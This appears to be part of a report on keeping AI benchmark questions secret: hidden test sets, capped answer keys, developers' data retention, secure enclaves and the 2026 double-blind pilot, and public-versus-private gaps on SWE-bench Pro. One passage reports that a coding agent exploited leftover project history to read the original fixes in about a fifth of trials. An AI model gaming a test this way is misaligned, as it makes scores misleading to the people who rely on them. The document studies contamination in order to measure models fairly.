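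If the public and hidden sets are equally hard, an evaluator can check for overfitting by comparing a model's scores on the two. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes an ARC-AGI-2 solver that its designer tuned on the 120 public test puzzles. It scored 76.1% on those and 72.9% on the semi-private set. According to the paper, the small gap suggests limited overfitting. But with only 120 puzzles in each set, the gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as 14 points, or the solver could be better on the hidden puzzles.

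ARC Prize accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 result from an outside team only if the two scores are within 3 points of each other. By the same arithmetic, a solver with no overfitting would fail this check by chance more than half the time. Matching the difficulty of the two sets should reduce the noise somewhat, but a 3-point limit still looks too strict for sets of this size.

ARC Prize also watches how the gap between scores on the public and semi-private puzzles changes over time. Models usually have more exposure to the public puzzles, so if the gap narrows, the semi-private ones may be leaking. This signal becomes less useful as models improve, because two scores close to 100% can't be far apart.

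For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation mostly stopped trying to match the public and hidden sets. The public games are only a demonstration, and the hidden ones use a wider range of mechanics. The Foundation keeps public scores off its official leaderboard. To show how little those scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games and describes them as saturation of the public set only.

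Making the sets different gives developers less to practise on, but it also makes the gap between the scores hard to interpret. In April 2026 the Foundation wrote that the hidden games were significantly more difficult than the public ones, but in its current testing policy it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Unless outsiders know which set is harder and by how much, they can't tell whether a gap comes from overfitting or from difficulty.

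### Private leaderboards and sealed tests

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models, runs a group of leaderboards called SEAL. Experts write the questions, which cover areas such as coding and mathematics, and Scale publishes none of the test sets. According to Truong and colleagues, Scale also excludes models that may already have seen the prompts through an API. This precaution matters because questions that Scale has sent to a commercial model are no safer than ARC Prize's semi-private puzzles.

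Scale also prepares training data for the companies whose models it ranks, which creates a separate risk. The same kinds of task may appear in both the data and the tests, so a developer could buy data that prepares its model for SEAL without seeing any of the questions. Truong and colleagues raise this as a concern but don't show that it has affected a score.

In NIST's face-recognition tests, developers submit compiled programs and NIST runs them on photographs that nobody else can access, so it does not have to send out its test data. Patrick Grother, a NIST computer scientist, told AFCEA, an association for defence and communications technology, that the images are "sort of hidden away". Under the rules in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), NIST supplies no training images. If a program tries to contact a server,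 NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

Developers can still learn about hidden photographs from their scores. NIST accepts only one submission every four months, which it says is partly "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data" and partly to save computing. The same limit was in place in April 2025. It gives a developer three scores a year in each part of the test, while Meta had 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before one release.

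NIST's *Speaker Recognition Sequestered Evaluation (SRSE) 2024* applies the same approach to software that recognises voices. Participants package everything their program needs, and NIST runs it on machines with no outside connection. This is practical for specialised software, but few developers of large commercial language models are likely to send one to an outside tester, because they guard their weights closely and the models need expensive hardware.

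NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which opened in July 2026, will show whether any of them do. Under the plan in NIST (2026), outside organisations can also contribute tests, each consisting of a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. The first three tests, listed in NIST's *AITE Overview*, have 641 items on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), 10,000 on checking genetic variants and 3,000 on spotting emergencies in images, which is enough for fairly precise scores. At launch, though, the only model in the results table was an open model called "Example Model 1".

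NIST's *AITE FAQ* says that NIST will protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, an official category for sensitive material that isn't secret. It also warns readers not to expect similar results on new data and tasks, which is again the problem of measuring the right ability. If developers won't hand over their models, protected hardware could run the test while hiding the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. This is related to the secure computation proposed in *TRUCE* (2024).

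### Retired and fresh items

The SAT, the American university admissions test, is a much older example of withholding. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions confidential, supervises the exam and forbids candidates from disclosing what they saw. Truong and colleagues point out that the limits of human memory also help to protect the test. A student may remember a few questions afterwards, but testing a model through an API sends its provider the full text of every question.

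The College Board has also long released some past papers for practice. Publishing questions after retiring them lets outsiders check them and their answer keys without damaging the current test, as long as the new questions aren't close copies. The evaluator then needs a constant supply of new questions. At the $500 per question we assumed earlier, replacing 50 of our evaluator's 200 questions each year would cost $25,000. Keeping the other 150 would help the evaluator tell whether a change in scores came from the models or from the new questions.

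Some evaluators replace the whole test every time. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2026) describes ArxivRoll, a system that builds a new benchmark from recent research papers every six months and uses it once. A program turns the papers into exercises such as putting passages in order or filling in gaps. Because nobody has to write the questions, replacing them costs little. But the test covers only skills that a program can turn into exercises, and an agent with web access could look up the original paper.

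*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) proposes tests whose items are so easy to generate that memorising them is useless. Its example is the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter in a text a fixed number of places along the alphabet. An evaluator can encrypt a new text for every test, but a developer can just as easily encrypt a million texts and train on them. The paper also proposes that each new test measure the same abilities at the same difficulty. This keeps scores comparable from year to year, but it also means developers know exactly which abilities to train.

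### Capping the highest possible score

Evaluators who want to publish their questions can include a way to detect leaks. *CapBencher* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2026) gives every question several acceptable answers and publishes only one of them, chosen at random. A mathematics question might end with an instruction to add either 1 or −1, at random, to the result. If the true answer is 18, both 17 and 19 are acceptable, and the answer key contains only one of them.

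A model that solves every question still can't know which answer the key contains. With $L$ equally likely answers per question, its expected score is $1/L$, or 50% when there are two. A score well above this cap suggests that the model has learned the published key. To rule out luck, Ishida and colleagues calculate how often a perfect but honest model would get at least $k$ of $n$ questions right:

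$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j}\left(\frac{1}{L}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{L}\right)^{n-j}$$

If $P$ is below 5%, they flag the model. For our 200 questions with two answers each, that takes at least 113 correct answers, or 56.5%.

The method can also detect overfitting to a hidden answer key. Ishida and colleagues took three open models that each scored about 40% on a capped test of school mathematics. A search program combined the models in different proportions, using only the score of each combination to improve the next. The final combination scored 56.5%, which mathematical ability cannot explain because the cap is 50%.

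Smaller leaks can go unnoticed. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 70% has memorised the published answers to 40 of our questions. It gets all 40 right and, on average, 35% of the other 160, for a total of 96, or 48%. This is below the cap, so the score does not reveal the leak. About 66 answers would have to leak before the model's expected score reached the flagging threshold. Ishida and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a trusted auditor with the true answers could look for partial leaks.

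A developer can also avoid detection by training on the true answers instead of the published ones. If the developer uses another model to work out the true answers, the trained model may learn all 200, but it still has to guess which version of each question is in the key. It therefore scores about 50%, the same as a model that can solve every question without having trained on the answers.

The cap also makes scores less precise. Doubling a capped score estimates the original one but also doubles the error. For our model with a true rate of 70%, one pass through the 200 capped questions would have a standard error of 6.7 points instead of 3.2, about the same as an ordinary test with 46 questions. This matters less on large benchmarks. Ishida and colleagues calculate that the standard error on MMLU rises from about 0.3 to 1.2 points, and find that rankings remain stable.

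### Publishing questions in a form that is hard to learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing questions as numbers that a model can use but can't easily train on. Most language models are transformers, networks that compute lists of numbers called "keys" and "values" for every token of a question at each layer. The model uses these lists to write its answer, and once it has them, plus one more list for the last token, it no longer needs the text. Standard training requires the text because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it. The evaluator would publish the numbers and the answers, but not the text of the questions.

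For this to work, turning the numbers back into text must be impractical, and a model must give about the same answers as it would from the text. The numbers must also work for more than one model, so Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest computing them on a widely used model and translating them for others. They cite attacks that recovered text from such numbers in models with an older design, but say these attacks work much less well on newer designs. In their paper, they argue for the idea using other researchers' tests of the separate parts and don't test a complete version.

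Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle for a small test. If each of our 200 questions is 500 tokens long, the numbers for one older open model would take up about 50 gigabytes, or 350 megabytes after compression. A bigger problem is that a model that can answer a question can probably repeat it too. The models in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* did so without being asked. A developer could run the test once, collect the restated questions and train on them.

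The method also isn't suitable for tasks in which the model's actions change its later inputs, which excludes most agent tests. Commercial models' APIs accept text rather than keys and values, and translating them requires access to the weights, so an outside evaluator would need the developer to run the test.

### Choosing what to withhold

The table compares how well these options protect against four ways a score can become misleading, assuming that the evaluator follows its own rules and nobody steals the items.

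| Form | Accidental leakage | Deliberate training on the items | Repeated testing | Learning the format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted or restricted files | Good protection | None, since users have the key | None | None |
| Public questions, secret answers | Partial | Weak, since another model can supply answers | Weak without a submission limit | None |
| A few public samples | Good | Depends on what developers do with API traffic | Needs a submission limit | Partial |
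| Matched public and hidden sets | Good for the hidden set | Same as above for the hidden set, and a gap may reveal training on the public one | Needs a submission limit | Weak, since the public set is good practice |
| Semi-private set | Good | Depends on developers keeping their promises | Needs a submission limit | Partial if the hidden items are varied |
| Private set on the evaluator's machines | Very good | Very good | Needs a submission limit | Partial if the hidden items are varied |
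| Items published after retirement | Good while in use | Depends on API traffic while in use | Good if replacement is frequent | Weak, since old items are good practice |
| Items generated for each test | Very good | Very good | Good | Weak if developers can copy the generator |
| Capped answers | Detects large leaks | Detects training on the published key only | Detects scores above the cap | None |
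| Keys and values instead of text | Good in theory | Weak if the model can repeat the question | None | Partial |

Our evaluator can't use the strongest option for its ten commercial models because it can't run them on its own machines. Capping the answers would make a test of 200 questions too imprecise. Splitting the test into 100 public and 100 hidden questions is also unattractive, because the evaluator could reliably detect a gap between public and hidden scores only if it were about 18 points or more. The margin of error on a hidden score of 70% would also grow from ±6.4 to ±9 points.

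The best choice is probably to keep all 200 questions unpublished and write ten more as public samples, which would cost $5,000 at our assumed price. The evaluator should test only models that are already on sale, and give each version a single round of five passes. It can publish the scores and settings but should keep the transcripts private, because the models may have repeated the questions in them. If it can afford to replace 50 questions a year, it can publish the retired ones for others to check. None of this stops a developer from saving the 200 questions when they arrive through its API, finding the answers and training the next model on them.

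## Keeping questions secret when they must be sent to the developer

A developer's servers have to read a question to answer it, so the secrecy of an unpublished test depends on the developer's rules about customer data and on whether the developer follows them.

### How long developers keep prompts

OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, but it keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to look for abuse. Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes a similar promise about training and adds that, for most models, the company doesn't keep conversations by default. However, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a retention period of 30 days for API prompts, so an evaluator should plan for 30 days.

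The rules are stricter for Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires at least 30 days of storage for Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and their successors, because some kinds of misuse become visible only across many requests.

| Service | Training on prompts | Normal storage | If a filter flags the prompt | No-retention option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI needs it to prevent harm | With OpenAI's approval |
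| Claude API, most models | Only with the customer's permission | 30 days at most | Up to 2 years | By contract |
| Claude API, Fable and Mythos models | Only with the customer's permission | At least 30 days | Up to 2 years | Only if Anthropic authorises it |

Some of the features most useful to evaluators keep data the longest. OpenAI's batch service, which handles large jobs, and its evaluation tool both store material until the customer deletes it, and neither qualifies for the no-retention option. OpenAI's Responses interface stores answers for 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Each new test starts a new retention period, so if our evaluator tests a new model from the same developer every two months, that developer's logs will contain a copy of the 200 questions about half the time.

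When a test covers dangerous abilities, the developer may keep the most sensitive questions the longest. Questions about weapons or computer intrusion are the most likely to trigger a filter, and Anthropic may keep flagged prompts for up to two years, even if the customer has a no-retention contract.

Buying access through a cloud company can change who holds the copy of the questions. When Amazon or Google runs Claude on its platform, the stored prompts stay with the cloud company. A Microsoft employee wrote in Microsoft Q&A's *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (2025) that OpenAI could not access prompts sent to its models on Microsoft's Azure. This keeps the questions from the company under test, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models.

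Test questions are less safe in consumer chat accounts. In 2025 OpenAI could train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. That year Anthropic began asking consumer users for permission to train on their chats, and it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. Its no-retention contracts don't cover consumer plans. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API also allowed it to use prompts from unpaid accounts to improve its products, but not prompts from paid ones, so a hobbyist on the free tier could give Google a whole test to use in this way.

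### What could happen and what is known to have happened

A developer that wanted the questions could easily find them, since the same 200 prompts would arrive five times from one account, perhaps registered in the evaluator's name. The API terms forbid the developer to train on the prompts without the customer's consent, but outsiders cannot inspect its logs or training data to check.

Questions can also leak by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that contracts and systems designed to keep no logs can fail to keep private questions out of later training. Many of them work at Google, which gives the admission some weight, though they were also presenting an alternative.

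The best-known evidence of exposure comes from ChatGPT's early days. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues reviewed 255 research papers and estimated that academics had exposed OpenAI's models to about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks within a year. The estimate covers material that OpenAI's data policy allowed it to train on, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so or that any score rose as a result.

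Trask and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xu and others that found strong signs of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. But a model can pick up a published benchmark from the web, so this isn't evidence about prompts sent through an API either. There seems to be no well-documented public case of a major developer breaking its API terms to train on an evaluator's questions. This is only mildly reassuring, because the detection methods available to outsiders would probably miss 200 questions in a huge training set. A developer has a strong commercial reason to keep to its terms, since its business customers send it far more valuable secrets under the same terms. A leak seems more likely to result from carelessness than from a decision to cheat.

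### How much a hidden answer key helps

The developer receives the questions without the answers, so it would have to produce its own key. Suppose the tested model scores 70% and the developer has a stronger internal model that scores 85%. Training the tested model on the stronger model's answers could raise its score to about 85% if it memorised all of them, including the mistakes. Training on the true key could raise it to 100%. Hiding the key therefore cuts the maximum inflation in this example from 30 points to about 15.

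The protection is strongest for questions that no model can answer, but those questions don't help rank the models. It is weakest for safety tests. If a prompt asks for help with a violent crime, the right response is obviously to refuse, so the prompt is the only thing to keep secret.

The answer key can also leak through the grader. Our evaluator uses a commercial model to compare each answer with the key, so the grading prompt has to contain both. If that model is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, as in our cost estimate, the evaluator pays OpenAI about $40 for the grading and sends it all 200 correct answers. The evaluator can avoid this by running an open-weight grader on its own machine or, when answers are short enough, by using ordinary code to compare them with the key.

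### Contracts, single use and trusted third parties

A no-retention contract is the weakest protection because the evaluator can't check that the developer honors it. It still removes the stored copy, where most accidental leaks would begin. ARC Prize's semi-private sets rely on such promises. Small evaluators may struggle to get a no-retention contract because OpenAI grants the option only to approved customers. OpenAI can also withdraw it for particular models while investigating a severe risk.

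Anthropic has somewhat relaxed its data retention rule for its strongest models. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the change followed complaints from business customers. Despite the headline, 30-day retention is still the default. Anthropic has offered some customers a temporary exemption for Fable models, but only for "their own internal business applications", which probably excludes a published benchmark. It is also introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

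Using each question only once gives better protection, because it works even if the developer is dishonest about storing the questions. The developer has already finished training the model when the questions arrive, so a leak can help only later models. All ten models would have to take the test within a few days, before any developer could release a version trained on the questions. The next generation of models would need 200 new questions, which would cost $100,000 on our earlier assumptions.

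New questions also make it harder to measure progress. If last year's model and this year's model answer different sets of 200 questions, the smallest gap the evaluator can detect in a single pass rises from 9.1 to 12.8 points. If the developer still offers the old model, the evaluator can restore the paired comparison by running it on the new questions for about $50.

A third party that both sides trust could run the test without giving the developer the questions, as NIST does for face recognition. The obstacle is again that developers guard their weights closely. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights to protect a benchmark.

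### How an enclave works

An enclave is protected hardware that runs a computation while hiding its contents from the machine's operator, so it can replace the trusted third party.

The protection begins in the factory, where the manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check whether a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in memory, so a cloud company's technician who examined the memory would find only scrambled data.

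The evaluator still needs to know what software is running inside. Attestation is the hardware's proof of this, and it relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file at all. In a typical design, the fingerprints form a chain:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, c_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $c_i$ is the code of layer $i$ and $\|$ means joining the two together. The firmware comes first, followed by the operating system and then the application. Changing a single character in any layer changes every fingerprint after it. The check then works as follows:

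1. The evaluator sends the enclave a random number.
2. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprints, the random number and a new public key that the enclave made when it started.
3. The evaluator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The random number shows that the report is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
4. The evaluator compares the fingerprints with the values it expects. If they all match, it sends the questions through a connection that only this enclave can decrypt.

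The expected values come from reproducible builds, where anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file and so the same fingerprint. An evaluator without the skill to do this can rely on someone who has done it.

Attestation shows which program is running, but that program could still contain an instruction to copy the questions to the developer. Both sides therefore have to read the code before they approve it, which is awkward when the code contains trade secrets. *Double Blind Evals* addresses this by letting each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. For example, a developer could hide how it combines ordinary mathematical operations, since adding two tables of numbers can't leak a question.

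### The trial with public data in 2024

OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software, first tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was deliberately small. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a public model from 2019, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions. The enclave ran in Microsoft's cloud on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with enclave features.

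Each side first published a fake version of its material so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material. Staff from both organisations then reviewed the code on a call and approved it. The whole process took 28 minutes. Loading the material, running the test and returning the results took the computer 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

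The trial used no secret material and would not have fully protected it if it had. Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the institute's test code. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture. OpenMined later wrote in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial provided useful feedback but missed the main goal, which was for two organisations to protect material that was actually confidential.

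### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) calls it double-blind because the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the prompts. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive commercial model from 2025.

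Two organisations tested it. AVERI, an AI-auditing nonprofit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed and covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own unpublished prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

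The method has seven steps, which OpenMined's PySyft software coordinates:

1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, the evaluator prepares the prompts and test code, and the two agree to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. The only extra power this gives is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed report and checks it.
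4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange fake versions of the model and the prompts for practice.
5. Each side uploads its real material and its code, with any secret parts blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and the proof that the hidden parts use only approved functions.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they chose in advance. The operator then shuts the enclave down.

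In the AILuminate test, AVERI held the keys to the prompts and the model's responses. Its own staff graded the responses, which avoided the leak through a commercial grader. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Because the prompts stayed secret, AVERI could use them again on Google's next model and still make a paired comparison.

Trask and colleagues (2026) report no scores and don't state how many prompts the testers used. The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can complete the procedure with real secrets, but gives no evidence about whether secrecy changes a model's score.

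### What the evaluators had to take on trust

An enclave is usually meant to stop a cloud company from reading the data unless the chip manufacturer helps it. This works well when the developer, the cloud company and the manufacturer are three separate businesses. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud. Intel made the main processor's protection and Nvidia made the graphics processor, but Google's services signed and verified the report that the evaluators used to check what was running. If those services had returned a false result, a fake enclave could in principle have passed the check without Intel's help.

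Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and two other weaknesses. Gemini's software contained proprietary parts that Google found too difficult to replace for the project, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The source code for the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders couldn't rebuild the system and get the same fingerprint because the build requires Google's private signing keys.

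Isaac and colleagues' claim that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" therefore holds only if Google's verification service and unseen code work as Google says they do. The method is still much better than an ordinary API. A badly configured log can leak questions from an API, whereas somebody would probably have had to tamper deliberately with the pilot's enclave to leak them. In this form, the method mainly protects against accidental leaks.

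Much of the remaining weakness comes from how the test is set up and could be fixed. The 2024 trial kept its stand-in for Anthropic's model on Microsoft's cloud, and its organisers note that anyone could run the verification service. Google could similarly place a model in an enclave at a competitor and have an independent body check the reports.

Enclaves also have flaws. *Attestable Audits* (2025), which built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, lists several kinds of attack that researchers have found. One is the side channel, in which an attacker learns secrets from signs such as how long a calculation takes. Larger systems would add new side channels, because the timing of messages between processors can reveal information about a model.

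Even with better hardware, the evaluator also can't tell whether customers get the same model that ran in the enclave, because attestation can confirm only that the enclave ran a particular file. Beers and Toner list protection against such a swap among the features still to come. Until then, an evaluator could send some public questions to both the enclave and the ordinary API and compare the answers with the statistical method that exposed altered copies of Llama.

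### Whether a small evaluator could use the method

Earlier tests by Nvidia found that its enclaves slow a model down by less than 5%, which would add at most $2.50 to a $50 run. A larger difficulty is that the pilot used a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, while the largest models need many processors working together. Trask and colleagues name extending the method to many processors as the next engineering step.

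The larger obstacle is that the developer must take part. It must upload its weights, adapt its software and have its lawyers and security staff approve the arrangement, and our evaluator would need ten developers to do this. Trask and colleagues consider this human work the main bottleneck. A developer can also refuse. In OpenMined's projects up to 2025, the model's owner could veto any question a researcher wanted to ask. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation may be necessary for important research that companies decline.

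A small evaluator could instead lend its questions to a larger organisation that already has such an arrangement, much as MLCommons did with AVERI. It would then have to trust one organisation instead of ten developers. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, describes a similar approach in medicine, where a shared platform tests AI on patient records without exposing the records or the model's code.

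The most convenient solution would be an ordinary API that runs inside an enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service of this kind, which publishes a checkable list of the approved models, software and system prompts. It also describes a technical approach that Anthropic has published for keeping prompts private in the same way. If developers offered this for their leading models, our evaluator could check the enclave's report and then send its 200 questions through a normal account, without negotiating with anyone. It would also have proof of which version of the model answered.

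## Evidence on whether withheld questions give truer scores

Keeping questions secret takes a lot of effort, which is worthwhile only if it makes scores more accurate. Researchers have trained small models with and without public test questions. Outsiders can't do this with a commercial model, so they have to compare old tests with newly written ones, or the published part of a benchmark with the hidden part.

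### New versions of old tests

An evaluator can write a new test to the same specification as an old one and give both to the same models. A model that does worse on the new test may have seen the old questions or overfitted to them. When Recht and colleagues did this for image recognition, they concluded that the models probably did worse because the new images were harder.

In 2024 Scale AI tested language models on GSM1k, a new counterpart to GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, some high-profile models showed signs of overfitting to the older test. If each test has 1,000 questions and a model gets about 70% right, such a comparison can reliably detect a drop in score from the old test to the new one only if it is at least about 5.7 points. Repeating the experiment today would show little, since the leading models solve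 nearly all school arithmetic problems.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) applied the same idea to software repair by collecting newer bugs. The best agent fixed 19.25% of them, while reported scores for leading agents on SWE-bench Verified exceeded 60%. This gap probably overstates any overfitting, because people had chosen the Verified tasks partly for being solvable, so newly collected tasks would probably be harder even for a model that had seen neither set.

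A comparison within the new test avoids that problem. Agents fixed 22.96% of the new bugs in projects that SWE-bench already used and 18.89% of those in other projects. Memorised answers to the old benchmark can't explain the 4-point difference, because all the bugs were new. Familiarity with the old projects could explain it, but so could ordinary differences between the two sets of projects. There seems to be no similar test of the commercial models of late 2026.

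### SWE-bench Pro's public and private tasks

SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in September 2025, has published the most useful figures on a public-private gap (a model's score on published items minus its score on comparable withheld ones). Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 programming tasks in three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
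| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Scores only |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither |

The held-out set would test overfitting better because Scale built it to mirror the public set. But Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* says that results for the held-out set won't appear on the public leaderboards. The only published comparison is therefore between open-source projects and startups' private code, which differ in other ways besides secrecy.

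The first results covered five commercial models on both sets:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

All five models did worse on the hidden tasks. Scale Labs takes this as evidence that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. Yet the models were already on sale when Scale published the benchmark, so none had trained on the published tasks. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the greater complexity of the companies' code.

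Earlier exposure could still account for part of it. The public tasks come from the history of open-source projects, so both the code and the original repairs were already online. Deng and colleagues chose projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. They expected this legal requirement to discourage AI developers from training on the code, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

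The choice of projects also adds a lot of noise. Scale Labs reports that every model scored below 10% on some projects, while some models scored above 50% on others. If a model's success rate varies between projects with a standard deviation of 15 points, having 11 projects in one set and 18 in the other would give the gap a standard error of 5.7 points, however many tasks came from each project. GPT-5's gap of 8.4 points would then be only about one and a half standard errors.

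### When the two scores come from different runs

In September 2026, Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, copied Scale's public and commercial leaderboards into one table. In that table, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 42.7% on the public tasks and 9.1% on the commercial ones. The gap of 33.6 points does not by itself prove massive contamination, though a reader could easily take it that way.

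In the original paper, the same model's gap was 8.5 points. Its commercial score hasn't changed since, but Scale reran the public tasks with a limit of 250 turns and no cost limit, as Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* states beside the new score. The public score rose from 17.6% to 42.7% under the looser limits, so about 25 points of the 33.6-point gap come from comparing two different runs. GPT-5's 26.9-point gap in Morph's table has the same problem.

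Software around the tasks can also distort the gap. According to a March 2026 bug report described by Morph, the virtual computers for SWE-bench Pro contained each project's full history, including the original fix. In a trial of 100 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, run with a harness called mini-swe-agent, exploited this 21% of the time. If the commercial tasks have the same fault, both scores are too high and withholding the tasks didn't help, because the answer was on the machine. If only the public tasks have it, the fault widens the gap even without any training on the test.

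### Faulty tasks

Mistakes in the tasks can have a similar effect. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro after it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and researchers reviewed the 731 public tasks and judged 200 (27.4%) broken. Experienced software engineers, with five reviewing each suspicious task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken.

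The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass fairly, a model could hardly score above 70% by fair means. But some faults make a task easier, because the tests are so lenient that an incomplete repair can pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers'. Not counting those tasks as unfair raises the ceiling to between 75% and 77%, still a few points below the best score. If the reviewers judged the tasks correctly, models must have passed some of the unfair ones. They may have guessed what the hidden tests required, or remembered or looked up the original repair.

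Nobody has published a similar audit of the commercial tasks. If 30% of the public tasks are faulty but only 10% of the commercial ones are, or the reverse, the gap in scores partly reflects that difference in quality. In September 2026 Scale released a second version of the public set with 642 validated tasks. Removing tasks that were too strict should raise public scores, so comparing the new version with the old commercial set could show a larger gap even if the models had not changed.

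### Older models as a baseline

The way around unequal difficulty is to measure the gap for models trained before the public questions appeared, and then see how much larger it is for newer models:

$$\text{excess gap} = (P_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{new}}) - (P_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{old}})$$

Here $P$ is a model's score on the public items and $H$ is its score on the hidden ones. If the hidden items are harder, that affects both generations and largely cancels out. The luck of which projects ended up in which set largely cancels out too.

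For SWE-bench Pro, the five models from 2025 can serve as the baseline. In Morph's table, GPT-5.4 scores 59.1% on the public tasks and 43.4% on the commercial ones. This gap of 15.7 points is 7.3 points wider than GPT-5's gap of 8.4. Treating the four scores as independent gives a margin of error of about ±9 points, so the difference between the two models' gaps could be due to chance.

A gap in percentage points also depends on how good the models are. GPT-4o's gap was only 1.3 points because it failed nearly everything in both sets. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are a better scale. In item response theory, which the shorter version of MMLU used, the logarithm of the odds is proportional to ability minus difficulty. If all the public items had one difficulty and all the hidden items another, the ratio of a model's public odds to its hidden odds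 would stay the same as models improved, even though the gap in points would grow and later shrink. Real sets mix items of different difficulty, so this holds only roughly.

The table applies this to the five older models and to the four newer ones whose public and commercial scores both come from mini-swe-agent:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points | 1.7 |
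| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 1.9 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 1.2 |

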